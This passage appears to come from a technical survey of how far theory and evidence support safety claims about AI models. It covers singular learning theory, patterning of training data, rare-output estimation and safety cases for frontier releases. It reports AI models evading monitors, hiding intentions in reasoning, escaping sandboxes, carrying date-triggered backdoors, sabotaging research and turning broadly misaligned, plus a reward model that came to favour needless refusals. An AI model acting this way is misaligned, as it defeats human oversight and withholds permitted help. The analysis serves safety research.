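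Buhl and colleagues accept this and assume that every error does as much harm as possible. The fourth claim then says that sabotage requires at least $Z$ bad actions and that the agent can't take that many in one run. An error rate alone supports the second part only weakly, because it is an average over runs. A model that made no errors in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth would have the same error rate as one that made ten in every run. If runs contain ten errors on average, the share with at least 50 can be as high as $10/50 = 20\%$. If errors were independent, that share would be less than one in a billion billion.

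The permanent error rate also changes the regret bound, which becomes

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big).$$

The first term, divided by $T$, tends to zero as training continues, but the second doesn't. With $\varepsilon' = 0.1\%$, the average loss stays near $0.001\rho$ per decision however long the company keeps training, because the reward signal doesn't detect the remaining errors.

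The datacentre is designed to keep $Z$ high. Each paper goes through several debates before anyone uses it, and the developers discard it if it fails any of them. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of exposing a false paper, about 1 in 1,000 false papers would pass ten debates. But a false paper that exploited a bias common to all the judges would pass every time. The resets should prevent one run from building on another's sabotage, although Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might follow the same plan without communicating. Subtle distortion across many papers, none of which contains a false statement, is even harder to rule out.

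They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, mainly because of the missing exploration guarantees and doubts about human judgement. Later experiments have not resolved either problem.

### Proposals for high-stakes use

The third and fourth claims both fail when a few errors can be catastrophic, because retraining comes too late. One of Buhl and colleagues' tentative proposals for that case is to run the debate before the assistant acts. The system would generate many candidate actions, and training would correct the bad ones before any were carried out. If 1% of candidates are bad and the errors are independent, the chance that five candidates are all bad is 1 in 10 billion. But a model that fails in one kind of situation may produce five bad candidates there. Even when there is a good candidate, the debate still has to identify it.

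If the remaining errors are accidents, it also seems reasonable to hope that most are harmless, because people are less likely to overlook a serious mistake than a trivial one. This is much less safe to assume if the model searches for seriously harmful actions that its judges won't recognise.

A more cautious proposal is to accept the limit and use the first very capable systems only in low-stakes settings, for research that might make later systems safe. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that a method developed to detect exploration hacking, which finds inputs on which a model would behave badly, could supply training data that resemble difficult situations in deployment. Developers could then train the model on such situations before it encounters them, but they would need a way to predict its behaviour from its training or internals.

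## Can theories of training or a model's internals predict its behaviour?

Many rules can fit the same training data, so a developer has to know which one a model has learned to predict how it will behave in a new situation. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) trains small transformers to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order, such as "))((". The rules "correctly nested" and "equal numbers of each" therefore fit the data equally well. Some networks learn one rule and some the other, depending partly on their random starting weights, and the difference shows only on the omitted strings.

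A developer who never thought of the second rule wouldn't know to test those strings. A theory of inductive bias that could predict which rule a model is likely to learn would be very useful.

### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is a theory of training for an idealised Bayesian learner. The learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The total probability of a rule the network could learn depends on how well the rule fits the data and how many settings of the weights implement it.

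The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how precisely a trained network's weights must be set to keep its loss nearly unchanged. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the network's own shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If the loss rises as $w^2$ when a single weight moves by $w$, the permitted range is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, the two weights together have $\lambda = 1/2$, because a change in $u$ can cancel a change in $v$. A solution with a low $\lambda$ is simple in the sense that its weights can be set less precisely.

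After $n$ examples with an average loss of $L$, the data multiply a solution's probability by $e^{-nL}$. They also rule out most nearby settings whose loss is more than about $1/n$ higher, which leaves a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The solution's total probability is therefore proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of this is its free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

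The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, while solution B has a slightly lower loss of 0.49 but a coefficient of 15.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 594 | A, by about 45 billion to 1 |
| 4,170 | 2,168 | 2,168 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,038 | B, by about $10^{23}$ to 1 |

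So the learner can switch quite suddenly from a simple rule to a more accurate one. If the losses are equal, as with the two bracket rules, only the coefficients matter. With 10,000 examples and coefficients that differ by 2, the odds are 100 million to 1 in favour of the simpler rule. Simplicity in this sense doesn't depend on what the developer wants, so if "go right" has a lower coefficient than "get the coin", the theory favours going right.

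The coefficient $\lambda$ is related to the compression bounds described earlier. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that, for large datasets, some code for the data has an excess length that depends on $\lambda$.

However, developers train networks with gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Wang and Murfet cite some evidence that gradient descent finds the solutions that the Bayesian learner favours, but they call this a hypothesis. Researchers also estimate $\lambda$ at a network that already implements the solution. They can compare two rules once they have a network that implements each, but they can't use the formula to list the rules that training might find.

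### A prediction about reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar formula for policies, with regret in place of loss. The main condition is that no single run can beat the best expected result from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It generally fails when outcomes depend partly on chance, as they do for an assistant that deals with people.

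They predicted from the formula that reinforcement learning would move in steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and that the coefficient $\lambda$ would rise at each drop in regret. They tested this in a grid where a mouse looks for cheese, which is in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random place in the rest. In one typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed reliably for the top-left region, and finally went straight to the cheese. The estimates of $\lambda$ rose at the transitions, as predicted, but they also drifted downwards in the last stage of every run, while the policy hardly changed. So $\lambda$ doesn't depend on behaviour alone.

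The formula also suggests why rare counterexamples fail to correct a wrong goal. Suppose a policy that heads for the corner loses 0.5 on each level where the cheese is elsewhere, and the correct policy's coefficient is higher by 5. The idealised learner then switches to the correct policy after about 9,100 episodes if such levels make up 1% of training, and after about 117,000 if they make up 0.1%. The direction of this effect matches Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results in similar grids. But the numbers are only illustrative, and Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between their idealised learner and gradient descent is still unknown.

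### Changing the data to change the rule

A susceptibility measures how some property of a model would respond if one training example counted for more. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the idea on a language model with 3 million weights. Researchers sample many slightly altered copies of the trained weights that still fit the data about as well. For each copy they record the property $\phi$, the loss $\ell$ on the example and the average loss $L$ on all the data. The susceptibility is then

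$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\; \ell - L).$$

Suppose $\phi$ is the loss on a set of difficult comparisons. If the copies that do badly on the example also do badly on those comparisons, $\chi$ is negative, and giving the example more weight should lower $\phi$. With a susceptibility for every example, researchers can work backwards from a desired change in $\phi$ to new weights for the training data. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

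They used it on the bracket task. According to the susceptibilities, strings that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets raise the coefficient of the nesting rule. Both rules reject such strings. The researchers added more of them and trained 100 new networks, and all 100 learned to count. Average accuracy on the missing strings fell from 31% to 0.4%, as predicted. Another set of strings, chosen to favour nesting, raised the average to 49.7%. This was also the predicted direction, but the strings didn't work as intended. They were meant to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, and lowered the nesting rule's more.

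This result is impressive because none of the added strings distinguishes the two rules. But the researchers knew both rules and had networks that followed each. A developer who knows that much can usually distinguish the rules directly by adding a few of the missing strings or moving the coin. Patterning would be most useful where people can describe an unwanted rule but can't reliably label the examples that would expose it.

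### Patterning a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 74,508 comparisons. Like many reward models, it overrated long and heavily formatted answers. On the RM-Bench benchmark, it was 87.6% accurate when the better answer had the more elaborate style, but 42.4% accurate when the worse answer did. They computed training weights that should narrow this gap and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on the hard comparisons and fell to 73.6% on the easy ones.

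Wang and colleagues had intended both changes, but they had not intended the drop in accuracy on sensitive-sounding questions that a model should answer. On the easy comparisons for these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the reward model could barely tell a helpful answer from a needless refusal. They traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3.

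That is a good diagnosis, but it came after the failure. A more detailed target that treated each subject area separately reduced the loss to 1.7 points. The method can protect a property only if someone includes it in the target. The theory also covers only small changes to the data. The changes here were so large that about 5% of the weights became negative, and the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs. They describe the success of such large changes as an empirical finding that the theory doesn't imply.

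The same training weights, without recalculation, improved a 27-billion-parameter model in the same family by 13.6 points on the hard comparisons, but improved a model from another family by only 2.8 points. The first result suggests that some features of generalisation are stable across model sizes.

### How far the measurements reach

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the largest models on which researchers have estimated these quantities are the 9-billion-weight reward model and Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns in a model with 14 million weights, and the clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

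It is less clear that the estimates measure what they are meant to in theory. The altered copies are supposed to stay close to the trained model, but in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. They built a stricter method and compared its results with the effects of switching off each of the model's 144 components. Components with higher coefficients tended to matter more on artificial bracket strings, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

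Within the stricter limits, nearly all of the estimate came from the ordinary curvature of the loss, which statisticians could measure long before singular learning theory existed. The theory's formula for free energy may still be right, but so far the measurements are weak evidence about what a large model will do outside its training data.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tries to predict behaviour directly from the weights using heuristic arguments, which don't require proof. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 harmful request in 1,000. They might miss the same requests, so a proof that uses only those figures can't establish a joint failure rate below 1 in 1,000. In a heuristic argument, an analyst assumes that the failures are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and estimates a joint rate of 1 in a million.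 If the analyst then discovers that both safeguards rely on the same list of words, they raise the estimate.

In *Research update*, the Alignment Research Center uses "heuristic estimator" to mean a fast program that weighs such arguments and returns a best guess at some number. Such a program could avoid the compounding errors that limited compact proofs. For 10,000 errors of size 0.001, a proof has to allow for a total error of 10, but if the errors' signs are independent, the typical total is 0.1.

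However, a heuristic estimate can be wrong by any amount. A safety claim based on one depends on nobody having missed an important correlation, and training might well create such correlations. ARC has also not settled which rules a good estimator should follow.

### Estimating rare outputs

One intended use is estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The model would almost never misbehave on today's inputs, but could do so all the time in 2032. If the estimated failure rate on today's inputs is $10^{-12}$, and no input becomes more than a million times as common, the new rate is at most $10^{-6}$. Ordinary testing can't establish a rate as low as $10^{-12}$, and forecasting from samples has to extrapolate.

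The first serious comparison of methods was *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2024). They used transformers with one to four layers and asked how often random inputs from a given source would make a particular token the model's top choice. They tried two kinds of method:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are.
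- **Activation extrapolation** fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and calculates its tail. If the token's score is on average 12 points behind the leader's, with a standard deviation of 2, a normal distribution puts its chance of winning at about $10^{-9}$.

Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better. This was slightly awkward for ARC's programme, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible if the trigger is well hidden. The comparison concerned single tokens, as does a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which splits a rare event into a series of likelier steps. Nine steps that each have a 10% chance, given the previous ones, make up an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$. A company would need to do this for events such as "the email misleads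 a customer", which involve more than a single token.

*ARC progress update* explains that ARC made its goal more concrete in 2025. ARC now aims to beat random sampling at estimating what a network does, using the same amount of computation. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including counting the solutions of random logic formulas.

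The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then reached the goal for one kind of neural network, as its 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported. An MLP is a plain network of fully connected layers. The method pushes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. If both inputs to the two-neuron network that we bounded by hand earlier are independent standard normal draws, each hidden neuron receives a normal input with variance 2. Its average output is therefore $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.56, and the network's average output is 1.13. In deeper networks the distributions are no longer exactly normal, and the method tracks the most important deviations.

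For a network with $n$ neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$, while ARC's method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy, although it often took longer on real hardware. With about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples require, it also sometimes estimated rare-output probabilities of $1/(100N)$ to within 30%.

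These networks were untrained, with random weights, and training creates the kind of structure that the method ignores. ARC suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which structure to track and updating it at every training step, but it hasn't shown how to do this. It hopes eventually to train models on such estimates, so that training would penalise a dangerous event even if it never occurs in any sample. If that worked for large models, it would be a big advance on testing. ARC describes the result as a base case and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

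### Finding the contexts in which a model would misbehave

A developer couldn't work out what to fix from a probability alone. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting bad contexts. The UK AI Security Institute describes this as determining whether an AI system contains enough information to construct contexts in which it might behave maliciously. Suppose the company's assistant writes honest code in every test but would insert a back door for one particular customer. With a solution, the developers could generate a realistic request from that customer and then add similar requests to the training data.

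No method can succeed in every case, because the assistant could contain a one-way fingerprint of a password, which is enough to recognise the password but not to reconstruct it. Someone would probably have to plant such a trigger deliberately, so the objection is weaker for behaviour that arises by accident in training. The Institute asks whether there is even a simplified class of models for which the problem is solvable but not trivial, and whether susceptibilities could be used to identify which change in the training data would cause a given change in behaviour.

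Developers can also use latent adversarial training, in which they alter the model's internal activations until it misbehaves, without searching for an input such as the password. But the altered activations may not correspond to any situation that could arise, just as some points in the verifier's box matched no real sentence.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a narrow change in training can alter a language model's behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.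 Betley and colleagues discovered this phenomenon, known as emergent misalignment, by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) soon reproduced the effect with other harmful data, such as bad medical advice, in models with as few as 500 million weights, and 99% of the answers were coherent, compared with 67% in the earlier work. The reward-hacking results of MacDiarmid and colleagues are a related case. A popular explanation, which researchers proposed after seeing the effect, is that the insecure code brings out a "malicious persona". This fits the security-class result, since nobody in that data is being malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* looks for an explanation in how similar the training data and the later behaviour appear to the original model. If that similarity proves reliable, developers could measure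 it before fine-tuning and predict the effect.

Details of the data also matter more than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the content, they could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly. A theory of how permanent the effect is, if based on the initial result, would therefore have mostly described the influence of response length.

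Even misalignment rates are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single rate captures the overall size of the effect reasonably well, but depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. Models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways, and a model with a low rate can still have changed a lot in one behaviour. A company that wants to rule out deception therefore needs a prediction about deception in particular.

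### Is generalisation regular enough to rely on?

There is a reasonable case that a model's behaviour can be predicted from its training or internals. Brown and Young's simple scores predicted about 90% of held-out choices in their mazes, patterning changed which of two rules a model learned in the predicted direction, and training weights carried over from a 9-billion-parameter reward model to one three times as large. The research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* proposes to build on such regularities by pairing many narrow training signals with tests of broader traits, and finding which changes to training alter the results. The hope is that models might come to favour aligned policies by default, which would help where developers can't detect a misaligned policy from its behaviour.

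One objection is that these predictions mostly concern alternatives that researchers had already identified. The reward model's needless refusals and the effect of insecure code on answers to unrelated questions were not among them, and came as surprises. The UK AI Security Institute calls most current explanations of failures outside the training distribution "post-hoc stories" rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted them. A commenter on the agenda also doubts that the inductive biases machine-learning theorists study reveal much about something as high-level as scheming. The agenda's author largely agrees, and avoids the term "scheming" for that reason.

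The sceptics currently have the stronger case, at least for safety claims. Regularities are already useful for choosing tests and training data, where a wrong prediction does little harm. To support a claim about untested situations, developers would need a record of predictions written down before training. If 59 independent predictions of one kind all came true, developers could use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that predictions of that kind fail less than about 5% of the time. Nobody has such a record for frontier models, and it would cover only the kinds of behaviour that someone had thought to predict.

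## What do safety claims about frontier models rest on now?

Developers release frontier models without a guarantee of how they will behave in new situations, so they have to justify each release in some other way. Some have begun to write safety cases, which safety-critical industries have historically used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to justify both developing and deploying a system.

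Suppose the company wants its assistant to migrate customers' databases for the next three months. The main claim of its safety case is that the assistant will not permanently destroy any customer's data in that time. The argument is that permanent loss would require both a wrong deletion and a failed backup. The company's evidence is test results, a record of successful restorations, and the code of the program that asks a person to approve deletions.

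A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the assistant's password might also give access to the backups. One mistake could then destroy both copies, so the argument would fail even if all the evidence were accurate. The company has to remove the defeater, perhaps by moving the backups to a separate account, or record it as a remaining risk. Searching for defeaters is the main difference between making a safety case and collecting good test results.

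### Four reasons to expect no catastrophe

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments for an AI system's safety into four types:

- **Inability.** The system can't cause a catastrophe, even if it tries. The evidence is that it fails at simplified versions of the tasks involved.
- **Control.** The system's surroundings would stop it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research sketched such a case for a model that might leak a company's data. A red team plays the part of the misaligned model and tries to beat the safeguards, which a blue team designs. The argument assumes that the model is no better at this than the red team.
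- **Trustworthiness.** The system could do great harm but won't, even in new situations.
- **Deference.** AI advisers whom people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe. The advisers then need a safety case of their own.

Inability is the easiest of these to test. In August 2024, the UK institute (AISI) considered capability tests sufficient for the models of the time, because those models lacked the abilities needed for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control.

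This argument no longer holds for hacking. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to argue that its safeguards would stop Astra from doing harm or that Astra wouldn't try to.

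Both arguments are harder to make. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches a case that a model will not cause a catastrophe by covertly pursuing its own goals, but describes the sketch as still lacking crucial details that a strong safety case would need.

### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's overview compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It draws these conclusions about misalignment:

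| Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Astra respects security boundaries and the limits of its task better than Sol | A new set of alignment tests |
| It shows less serious misbehaviour on coding work | A simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which it received about half as many flags as Sol |
| It is less likely to take destructive actions on a computer | Tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings |
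| Misbehaviour in use is more visible, and there is some protection against it | Automated monitoring whenever customers' use involves tools |
| It can sometimes evade that kind of monitoring | Tests in which researchers pushed it to evade the monitors |
| It probably doesn't hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text | Investigations that found no sign of this |

The overview contains no formal guarantees, such as a theorem about Astra's behaviour or a bound on how often it will misbehave in new situations.

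Most of the evidence is also comparative. A model can be twice as well behaved as its predecessor and still not be safe enough, especially if it is much better at hacking.

The flag counts are hard to interpret because a monitor flags only the misbehaviour it detects. Suppose Sol misbehaved seriously on 100 of the tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them. Forty flags for Astra would then mean serious misbehaviour on 50 tasks if the monitor still caught 80% of cases, but on 100 tasks if it caught only 40%. Detection may have fallen, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many monitors read. But the findings on evasion come mostly from tests that told the model to evade, so they don't show that detection fell this far in ordinary work. OpenAI would need to measure the detection rate for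 each model before it could convert the flags into a rate of misbehaviour.

The tests also change. OpenAI (2026) updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations 19 days after the release and added the new results to the model's system card, the document that describes its testing. This is good practice, but only the older results were available on the day of the release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also argues by comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid starting from nothing with every release, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the conclusion about Opus 5. In September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred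 to its "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. If such doubts apply to the first model in a chain of comparisons, they apply to every later one.

### OpenAI's plan for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

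OpenAI's training guidelines combine two of Clymer's arguments, trustworthiness and control. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures. To make the model more trustworthy, developers should remove exploitable tasks from the training data, penalise attempts to cheat, track whether the model recognises tests, and block the run if it crosses set thresholds. To control the model, they should attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run) using versions of the model from the same training run. A live monitor should alert a person on call and pause the run automatically.

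Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitor. This rule protects a premise of the control argument. To help find defeaters, staff write dissents describing how the run could go wrong, and several senior people have to approve the run.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls this far better than current practice, but doubts that following every guideline would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One reason is that the method relies on listing risks, so it misses any that nobody thinks of. Mowshowitz also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. This makes statistical sense, because if safeguards stop 99% of attempts, developers who record only the successful ones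 discard 99% of their data about what the model tries to do.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. Alignment matters more once people outside the company use the model. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the Astra system card calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm in a large-scale release and says there is "no substitute for this".

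So safety claims depend most on the trustworthiness argument in the situations that differ most from training. A theorem about new situations would be most useful there, but developers don't have one.

OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to check parts of the argument. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims:

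1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If the monitors have a 50% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others, three attempts will all go unnoticed 12.5% of the time.

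Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but points out that it gives the assessors less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman have since proposed common standards that would require every developer to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the requirements for passing the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is difficult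 to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A safety case that relies on a model being below the threshold would have all these problems.

### Adding a theorem to a safety case

Suppose the company adds a monitor that stops the assistant's harmful actions, and claims that the monitor misses at most 5% of them. It tests the monitor on 10,000 harmful actions, and the monitor misses 3%. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of

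$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.001)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.019,$$

so the true rate is at most 4.9%, and the bound fails with a probability of only 0.001. The theorem has its usual premises, though: independent test cases, correct labels, and harmful actions in use that come from the same source as those in the test.

Let the company be 90% confident that all the premises hold. The probability that they hold and the bound doesn't fail is then at least $0.9 \times 0.999$, or about 90%. That leaves up to about a 10% chance that the company's claim lacks support. In general, if $p$ is the confidence in the premises, $\delta$ is the theorem's chance of failure, and $q$ is the chance that the claim is false when the premises fail, then

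$$P(\text{claim is false}) \;\le\; p\,\delta + (1-p)\,q.$$

(This treats $\delta$ as the right degree of doubt even after the company has seen the data, which is a simplification.)

A claim without support can still be true. If $q$ is 50%, the chance that the claim is false is about 5%. But if the company knows nothing about $q$, it has to allow for a chance as high as 10%.

Doubling the number of test cases would let the company cut the theorem's $\delta$ from 0.001 to one in a million at the same margin, but the upper limit would fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%. Raising its confidence in the premises to 99% would lower the limit to 1.1%, even with $\delta$ still at 0.001. So once a theorem is reasonably strong, nearly all further effort should go into checking its premises.

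The doubtful premise for the monitor is that harmful actions in use resemble those in the test. An assistant that misbehaves in a new job may do something the testers never tried, and one that acts to avoid detection will choose the actions the monitor is most likely to miss. Given the results of OpenAI's evasion tests, 90% confidence in this premise seems too high for Astra's monitors.

Even a mathematical proof rests on premises of this kind. The company can prove that a short program blocks every forbidden write, but this protects the customers' files only if the assistant has no other way to reach them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had reached outside organisations' systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The premise that a model is isolated can therefore be false,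 and OpenAI now accepts that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### Why three arguments may be little better than one

The usual remedy is several layers of protection. Suppose the company has three arguments that its assistant won't misuse its access, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is $0.1^3$, or 1 in 1,000.

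Now suppose the arguments rest on alignment tests, a simulation of past tasks, and red-teaming. All three assume that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Let this premise have a 5% chance of being false, in which case all three arguments fail. To keep each argument's total chance of failure at 10%, its chance of failing for some other reason has to be about 5.3%. The chance that all three fail is then

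$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

or about 5%, which is 50 times as high as the independent calculation suggested. Adding ten more arguments of the same kind would never bring it below 5%.

An argument that doesn't share the premise is much more valuable. If the company also keeps backups that the assistant can't reach, and they have an independent 10% chance of failing, the total falls to about 0.5%. The backups are no more reliable than any of the three tests, but they don't depend on the assistant behaving the same way when it recognises a test.

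OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Some of these layers probably depend on the same assumptions. If a model's written reasoning stops revealing what it intends, both the monitoring and part of the evidence for alignment become weaker. A model good enough at hacking to leave its sandbox might also be able to interfere with the system that records its actions. OpenAI proposes to address this second problem by storing those records in a form that nobody can alter. The first problem is harder, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

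### Is informal evidence enough?

Proponents of quantitative guarantees, such as the Guaranteed Safe AI researchers, think this kind of evidence can't support claims about catastrophic risks. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, raises the problem of failures too rare for tests to catch. Even if Astra had completed 54,000 tasks without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 18,000, by the rule of three. At a million tasks a day, that would allow up to about 56 failures a day.

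How much assurance is enough also depends on the stakes. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks a company should do reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. If that is hard to guarantee, Heelan adds, it is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did pay, but not if the damage could be unlimited. Mowshowitz's rule seems better, since an average failure rate is a sensible measure only when the stakes are low.

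The best defense of informal evidence is that mature engineering fields rely on it too. DO-178C, the main standard for flight software, requires developers to show that they followed a demanding process of reviews and tests, in which formal proofs can replace some tests. It doesn't require a proof that the software is safe or a numerical failure rate. Nuclear engineers do calculate probabilities, but mostly from the failure records of pumps, valves and operators. Both industries also monitor their systems in use and investigate accidents.

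AI developers can learn from use in the same way. After its long-running model failed in unexpected ways, OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

This is a strong reply to anyone who insists on a proof, but a much weaker defence of the evidence that developers have now. Aircraft engineers can specify what each part has to do, and they have decades of records for similar parts. Nobody can write such a specification for the components of a trained network, and developers replace their models every few months, before they have collected much of a record. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which an aircraft wing does not.

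David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, argues that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough". He wants them to have the kind of redundant protection found in nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. This would require better engineering, but no theorem about learning.

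A team building a safety case may stop looking for reasons to doubt that the system is safe. Written dissents and outside assessors help with this, and even rough numerical estimates of risk would too. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and engineers have to defend the estimates they compare with it. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that serious flags fell by about half, but gives no estimate of how likely the model is to cause serious harm.
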